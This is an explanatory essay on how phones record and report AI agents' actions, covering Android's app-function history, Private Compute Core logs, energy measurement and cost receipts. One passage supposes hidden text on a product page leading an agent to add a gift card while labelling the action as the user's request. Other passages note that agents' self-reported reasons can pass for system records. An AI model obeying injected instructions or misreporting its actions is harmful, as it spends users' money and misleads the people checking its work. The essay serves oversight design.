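The log of app-function calls in Android's source code is more detailed than the promised history, although it leaves out the function called and the items involved. Liao's *Merge "Add AppFunctionAccessDatabaseHelper" into main* shows that in an early version, each row could also hold a link to the user's original request and an identifier that groups related calls.

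Android fills in the agent's identity, the app and the times itself. The agent supplies the kind of interaction, the link and the group identifier, and can leave them all blank. A single row therefore combines what the operating system observed, such as "Gemini called the grocery app at 6:02", with what the agent claims, such as "because the user asked". Showing both in the same typeface on a settings page would make the agent's claim look as reliable as the system's record.

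Google's *AppInteractionAttribution*, the reference page for a later version of this label, lists three causes an agent can give for an action: a user's query, a task the user scheduled, or something else, which the agent must describe in its own words. The link can take the user back to the conversation that started the task. But Android opens it in the agent's own app, so a user who follows it to find out why the agent used the grocery app reads the agent's account again.

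The history has no field for the result of a call. According to aospbooks, Android can add an entry whether a call succeeds or fails, so a refused order and a completed one might leave similar entries. The early code also includes a command that deletes all entries in which a given app was the agent or the target. The code doesn't show when Android runs this command, but it's probably when the user uninstalls the app. If so, someone who removed a misbehaving agent would also erase the phone's record of its calls.

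System records can also have ordinary bugs. The early version saved the time of each call as the number of milliseconds since the phone last restarted, but the command for deleting old entries compared that number with the calendar date. Every entry would have looked decades old, and the first clean-up would have deleted them all. Liao's later change, *Add AppFunctionAccessHistoryProvider*, added the calendar time to each request, which makes a correct comparison possible. Developers can find and fix this sort of bug by reading the code, but they can't find and fix a model's mistake about an address that way.

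The same change controls who can read the history. Software needs a special system permission to read it, and each user account on the phone has a separate history. An ordinary Play Store app therefore couldn't use it to discover that somebody has been using a pharmacy or dating app. The restriction also prevents an independent auditing app from showing users what their agents have done, so users depend on Google or the phone's maker to build the page that shows this.

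That page may not name every component. Google's *AppInteractionContract*, a reference for reading the newer history, describes a list of packages that should appear together as "Device assistance". Grouping minor system components would keep the page short, but if the group included an important agent, the user couldn't tell which software had opened the app.

Google also seems to be widening the history beyond app functions, since its newer reference pages use the broader term "app interaction". They don't specify whether this includes screen automation. Google's *AppInteractionSession* lets an agent group its actions into a session, which keeps track of the user's consent so that the agent doesn't have to ask twice for the same app. A history organized by session would be easier to read, since it could show one grocery order instead of nine separate calls. But the agent would decide what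 belongs in a session, and could include a flight search with the grocery order.

#### Private Compute Core logs

The most detailed logs that users can open today cover data leaving Android's Private Compute Core, rather than what AI agents do. Private Compute Core is an isolated part of Android that processes sensitive data for features such as Live Caption, which subtitles speech. *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a page in the August test version where users can log this outgoing data.

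A "Limited" log keeps part of the data for up to three days, while a "Detailed" log keeps the raw data for up to 12 hours. Each stops at 100 megabytes. Users can download the logs, delete them, turn logging off, or read summaries for particular features.

These logs could help a specialist check whether a feature sends out more than it should. They probably contain nothing about the grocery order. Google presents Private Compute Core as protection for features that draw on the user's surroundings and habits, such as Magic Cue, which suggests useful information without being asked. Google describes Gemini's work in apps separately.

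### What the system record misses

When Gemini Spark places an order from Google's servers, a history might show that Gemini was active, but it would show the same thing if the user had asked about the weather. People could wrongly conclude from an empty history that no agent had bought anything. The history would need a notice that it leaves out work on remote servers, or Google would have to add Spark's log, marked as the agent's account.

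Even on the phone, the record doesn't show what the agent did inside an app. The entry "Gemini used the grocery app for three minutes" would be the same whether the agent filled a cart, changed the delivery address or spent the whole time on a pop-up.

Purpose is harder to record than either of these. A product page might contain hidden text telling the agent to add a gift card to the cart. If the agent did so, it would still label its calls as the result of a user's query, because it had opened the grocery app when the user asked for groceries. That label would be accurate for the session as a whole but misleading for the gift card. Android could detect that the user made a request at six o'clock, but to work out which actions served that request, it would have to interpret both the request and the actions. A second model could attempt this, but its answer would also be the output of a learned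 system.

Google promises that key parts of its security software will be open to inspection and that outside experts will audit them. Inspection and audits can show whether Android records what it is supposed to, but not why a model chose an address.

### The privacy cost of a fuller log

Android could record much more by saving every function call with its parameters and a screenshot at every tap. Anyone investigating a wrong order would then have almost everything the agent had to work with.

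Anyone else who got hold of the log could learn private things about the user. A grocery list can reveal a pregnancy or an illness, and a month of errands would show where someone lives, who they write to and when they are out. Screenshots would also capture messages from people who never agreed to be recorded. A thief who unlocked the phone or a controlling partner who knows the passcode could read all this. An agent with permission to read the log could send it to a server by mistake.

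Google's design for the Private Compute Core logs has the same conflict. Siddiqui reports that when a user switches to the detailed log, Android warns that it may contain sensitive personal information, and keeps it for only a sixth as long as the limited log. Deleting the detailed log sooner protects privacy, but the log may be gone by the time a user needs to check a grocery order, since people often notice a mistake only at delivery.

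A phone could reduce the conflict by keeping different details for different lengths of time. Android could keep a record of which agent acted, in which app and when for a month, since this takes up little space and reveals relatively little. It could save the values only for actions with lasting effects, such as payments, messages and deletions, and only as they appeared on the approval screen. For the grocery order, it would save one short entry with the twelve items, address and total that the user approved, which they could compare with the shop's receipt.

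The phone should encrypt such entries and require the owner's fingerprint or passcode before showing them. Users should also be able to delete them, even though this lets someone erase evidence that another member of the household might want. A log that nobody could delete would be better evidence, but some people would have good reason to turn it off before it recorded anything.

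## How can a phone report what an agent uses and costs?

A full account of the grocery order needs figures from the phone, the agent's provider and the shop. The shop's receipt shows $84, but the order also used battery charge, mobile data and perhaps part of a monthly AI allowance, which the shop can't measure.

| Resource | Who can count it | If the agent runs on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | The phone, as an estimate | The phone uses very little; a data centre uses the rest |
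| Heat | The phone's temperature sensors | The phone stays cool |
| Processor time and memory | The phone | The phone's figures stay close to zero |
| Mobile data | The phone, app by app | The phone counts only its own messages to and from the server |
| Paid usage allowance | The agent's provider | The provider counts it the same way |
| Money spent in apps | The shop or payment company | The shop counts it the same way |

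If Gemini Spark places the order from Google's servers, the phone's battery page will show almost no battery use, and only Google could report how much energy the servers used. Using the servers does save the user's battery. In *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), polishing a piece of text with a language model on the phone took at least 38% more power than sending the job to a server.

Most screen-automation agents run their model on a server and perform only the actions on the phone (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *MobileExplorer*). The battery page would then count the power used by the shop's app and by uploading screenshots, but not the power used by the model.

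Somebody still has to pay for the model's work. A short task in the AOHP experiments took roughly 650,000 tokens, which would cost about 33 cents at a hypothetical price of 50 cents per million tokens. Failed attempts also use up a user's monthly allowance, because the provider counts those tokens too.

### How phones estimate battery use

Android mostly estimates how much of the battery each app has used. The phone's maker supplies a power profile, a file that lists the current each component draws in each state, such as a processor core running at a particular speed. Android records how long each app used each component and multiplies that time by the listed current. It shows the results for each app in its battery settings, and iOS has a similar list in its own.

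These estimates use a fixed list of values, which becomes less accurate during long sessions with a language model because a hot phone slows its processor and its chip leaks more current. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the battery directly on a Galaxy S25 Ultra. A small app read the battery's voltage and current ten times a second, and the researchers subtracted what the phone used when idle. They ran each test 30 times, with 200 seconds of cooling after each run.

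Someone ordering groceries won't repeat the order 30 times, with breaks for the phone to cool, as an energy test might. During a real order, the screen is on and the map is using the phone's location, so the battery's total current can't show how much the agent is using. *ARENA* (2025), a tool for measuring the energy use of Android apps, also averages several runs because background processes change the readings.

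Some phones measure energy more precisely, with separate counters for the main processor, the graphics processor and the NPU, a processor designed for AI models. Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) read these counters in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* They chose Xiaomi phones partly because these are easy to root (free from restrictions on what software can access). According to *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), developers can also use Android's debugging tool to see the battery history and background processes that never appear on any screen.

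Ordinary apps get less information. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on an iPhone 16 Pro, where iOS gave the test app only the battery level and a general heat rating. An independent agent could report that the battery fell from 64% to 62% during the order, but the map may have caused most of that drop.

### Does the energy belong to the shop or the agent?

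Android keeps its usage figures by app. For an order on a virtual display, its general method would divide the energy roughly like this:

- The shop's app gets the energy for loading and drawing its pages.
- Gemini's app gets the energy for capturing the screen and communicating with the model.
- Android itself gets the energy for running the virtual display and passing on taps.
- If the model runs on the phone as a shared service, that service may get the model's energy, which is probably the largest part.

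Google may treat automated sessions differently, but if it uses the general method, a user could find the grocery shop's app high in the battery list on a day when they never opened it. They might then delete the app, even though the agent caused the battery use. But assigning everything to Gemini would hide a badly written shop app that drains the battery no matter who operates it.

Android could record both the app that used the energy and the agent that caused the work. Its WorkSource mechanism already lets software assign the battery use of a job to the app that requested it. Android also tracks which apps an agent is operating and when it started. For a shopping app, the battery page could keep the existing figure and add "most of this during an order by Gemini". The agent's share should appear as part of that figure, because a separate entry would count the same energy twice.

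To know how much the agent added to the phone's resource use, a user also needs to compare it with placing the order by hand. That would have kept the screen lit for several minutes, and the shop's app would have loaded many of the same pages. An agent that works on a virtual display doesn't need the screen lit, so using it may save battery if the model runs on a server and the phone is in a pocket.

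### Measurements of agents on phones

Running the model on the phone keeps screenshots private and lets the agent work without a connection to its provider, but it is slow. In *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs*, Dong and Jiang (2026) tested agents on a Xiaomi 17 with Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. A conventional agent took 24.2 seconds per step.

Generating output took most of that time. In one test, the NPU processed 1,473 input tokens a second but generated only 17.9, so generating one token took as long as processing 82. The conventional agent generated about 319 tokens at each step, mostly reasoning, which would take nearly 18 seconds at that speed.

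Dong and Jiang's own system, DroidPrefill, gives the model a lettered list of possible actions, such as "A. Tap Add to cart". Once the model has read the list, the software checks how strongly the model favours each letter. If one is clearly ahead and the action is a suitable type, the agent performs it immediately. Otherwise, the model writes a short note before choosing. This reduced the model's writing to about 27 tokens and the delay to 4.6 seconds per step. With everything running on a real phone, including the apps, a step took 5.0 seconds.

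DroidPrefill is still unreliable. In its best configuration, it completed 37.7% of easy tasks and 7.3% of the medium and hard ones.

#### From seconds to battery charge

Dong and Jiang did not measure power, but Cai and colleagues reported energy per token and tokens per second for the same kind of phone. Multiplying the two gives the power the chip drew while Llama 3.2 3B, a slightly smaller model, was generating text: about 3.6 watts on the graphics processor, 6.2 watts on the NPU and 8.7 watts on the main processor.

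Suppose an errand takes ten steps of 15 seconds each on the NPU. At 6.2 watts, the model uses 10 × 15 × 6.2 = 930 joules. A battery of 19.25 watt-hours, a common size, holds 69,300 joules, so the errand uses about 1.3% of the charge. It would use 0.8% on the graphics processor and 1.9% on the main processor.

The next table uses Dong and Jiang's measured delays instead of the 15 seconds. The last column is the energy divided by the success rate, which gives the average energy per completed task. This average holds if the agent keeps trying until it succeeds, with the same chance of success each time, and if failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

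| Agent on the Xiaomi 17's NPU | Time per step | Ten steps at 6.2 watts | Easy tasks completed | Energy per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 24.2 seconds | 1,500 joules (2.2% of the battery) | 10.7% | 14,000 joules (20%) |
| DroidPrefill | 4.6 seconds | 285 joules (0.4%) | 23.0% | 1,240 joules (1.8%) |

Failures therefore matter more than how much a single attempt uses. If the conventional agent reported only the successful attempt, the user would see 2% for a job that used 20% on average.

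These figures are rough because Cai and colleagues measured only the chip, with the screen and network connections off. But Ehsani and colleagues measured at the battery and got figures of a similar size. On the Galaxy S25 Ultra's main processor, writing one summary of up to 100 tokens took about 50 joules with the smallest model, Qwen2-0.5B, and more than 300 with the largest, Gemma-2-9B. Ten such summaries would use between 0.7% and more than 4% of the same 19.25 watt-hour battery.

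#### Reading the screen as a picture

The fastest version of DroidPrefill reads a text description that apps provide for accessibility tools such as screen readers. Agents that work from screenshots take longer. Huang and colleagues report a delay of about 40 seconds on a Galaxy S24 for MAI-UI-2B, a small model that reads screenshots. On the Xiaomi 17, Dong and Jiang found that processing a screenshot at or near full resolution took more than 80 seconds. Shrinking the images to 512 by 512 pixels cut this to a few seconds but removed fine detail, which in a grocery app might include the size of a carton.

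While the model generates its next action, MobileExplorer taps promising buttons in the live app, records what they open and then goes back. With this method, an agent completed test tasks in an average of 186 seconds, about 16% less time than without it.

The saving comes with a risk when the agent shops. If a tap adds oat milk to the cart, going back a page won't remove it. When going back fails, MobileExplorer returns to the home screen and repeats the agent's earlier actions, which could add other items twice. A phone that reported only time and battery use would make this agent look better, even if it had left extra food in the cart.

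#### Heat and memory

Heat slows a model down during longer work. Tummalapalli and colleagues had phones write the same long essay 20 times with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its peak speed within three essays, while a Galaxy S24 Ultra lost about 15% over all 20. A phone could underestimate how long a task will take if it estimated from the first few steps. Cai and colleagues cooled their phones to below 28°C before each test, so the speeds they measured are closer to the best case.

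Heat readings can also lag behind the phone's performance. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) reports that the iOS heat rating took 26 minutes to return to normal after the phone stopped training a model, more than four times as long as the phone's speed took to recover. Training is heavier work than running an agent, but an agent that waited for a normal rating could delay an order unnecessarily.

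Users may notice the effects of an agent's memory use without recognizing the cause. A model made up of four billion numbers, stored at four bits each, takes up about two gigabytes of memory, plus the space it needs to work. Android may have to close other apps to make room, so a map the user had open could need to reload when they return to it. In Ehsani and colleagues' early tests, their models did not run reliably on cheaper phones because of limited memory and overheating.

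### How Android and iOS keep background work visible

Android lets an app keep working after the user leaves it if the app runs a foreground service, which normally must show a notification. Since Android 13, users have been able to swipe most of these notifications away, but the panel at the top of the screen still lists the active apps, each with a button that stops the whole app, not just one task. Android 15 limited services that transfer data or process media to a total of six hours a day in the background.

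The list of active apps shows that work is going on, but not how much it uses. An agent that has compared delivery slots for two minutes would look the same as one that has been stuck on a pop-up for two hours. The list would probably name the agent and not the shop's app, because an app running on a display doesn't need a foreground service to stay active. Even if the six-hour limit applied to agents, it would be too long to protect the battery, because a model running nonstop at 6.2 watts would empty a full battery in about three hours.

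iOS 26, released in 2025, added continued background tasks for work that a person starts and then leaves, such as exporting a video. According to Apple's *BGContinuedProcessingTask*, the app must be in the foreground when the task starts and must report the task's progress. iOS shows that progress in a Live Activity, where the user can cancel the task. If the phone runs short of resources, iOS first ends the tasks that have made little or no progress.

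Judging tasks by their progress should catch an agent that is stuck, but progress is a poor measure of what a task uses. An agent that waits an hour for a delivery slot makes no progress and uses almost nothing, so iOS might end it before a busy task that is draining the battery. The user also has to start each task, so a standing request such as "order milk whenever we run low" would need a server to do the waiting.

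Apple has a separate entitlement, a permission that developers declare in their app, for using the graphics processor in these tasks. The entitlement matters for agents with their own model, because Tummalapalli and colleagues' test app ran its model on the iPhone's graphics processor. Without it, an app might have to run its model more slowly once the user switched to the map.

### Forecasts, running totals and receipts

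A phone could report costs before, during or after an errand. The figures in this table are invented.

| Report | Example for the groceries | What the user can decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "About $84, 1–3% of battery, 10 MB" | Whether to start now, and whether to use a server | Sold-out items and failed steps are hard to predict |
| Running total with a limit | "$61 in the cart, 1.2% of battery. Pauses at 3%" | Whether the agent should continue | The limit may stop the agent just before it finishes |
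| Receipt | "$84 paid, 1.6% of battery, 9 MB, two attempts" | Whether to use the agent again or dispute a charge | It comes too late to prevent the cost |

#### Forecasts

A forecast of use and cost should give a range, because the number of steps a task will need can't be known in advance. MobileExplorer's agent averaged about nine steps per task, but some tasks in the same benchmark take more than 15. Zou and colleagues add that, without a lot of extra computation, it is hard to predict how much a model will write. Past orders are probably a better guide, since a household's orders from the same shop should be similar.

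Most people don't need to see a forecast that an agent will use 1% of their battery, because that little charge isn't worth the attention needed to read the forecast. The phone could calculate the forecast but show it only when it affects a decision, for example when 4% of the battery is left or the user is abroad and paying for data by the megabyte.

A forecast could also help the phone set the agent's speed. Zou and colleagues found that running Qwen2-1.5B about 20% slower on a phone produced 40% more tokens per joule of NPU and memory energy. They argue that people read more slowly than a phone can generate text. Nobody reads a background agent's reasoning as it appears, so the agent could run even more slowly, as long as it finished before the delivery slots filled up.

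#### Running totals

A battery limit should be more flexible than a spending limit. If the user allows $90, the agent should never spend $91. But if the user allows 3% of the battery and the agent has used 2.9% with one step left, stopping wastes almost all the charge it has used. The agent should weigh the energy it still needs against its chance of finishing. An agent that has failed at the same pop-up three times should probably stop, even if it has used only 1% of the battery.

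*AgentStop* (2026) proposes saving energy on people's own devices by stopping agents early. Its tests calculated the energy used in each step, separately for the model and its tools. They ran on an M1 Max MacBook, where macOS let the researchers log power readings ten times a second. An independent agent on an iPhone has no such readings for individual components, so the operating system would have to keep a running total of the agent's energy use.

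Android could enforce limits on time and mobile data because it counts both. To limit spending, it would need the shop or the payment company to supply the amount and wait for approval.

#### Receipts

A receipt should include failed attempts and label each figure with its source. The shop's $84 is exact, but the phone's 1.6% for battery use is an estimate that could easily be off by half. The user can immediately compare the $84 with the total they approved. The battery figure is more useful as a monthly total, which could show that the agent uses far more battery power than the user expected.

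People may overlook any of these reports if they are small. Most people overlooked the camera and microphone indicator, and a battery percentage is less alarming than a hidden recording. A warning is more likely to be useful if it offers a choice, such as "Battery at 4%. Finish on the server, or wait until you charge?"

#### What phones offer for agents

Phones already provide some of these figures. The shop's checkout shows the exact price before payment, and the shop sends a receipt afterwards. The battery settings on Android and iOS estimate each app's battery use, but they don't add the shop's and the agent's use into one total for the errand.

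Phones offer less support for running totals. Android Halo has no field for cost, and the progress an app reports in Apple's continued background tasks does not measure energy or money. With these features alone, a user who wants a limit has to include it in the request, such as "spend no more than $90", and rely on the agent to follow it.
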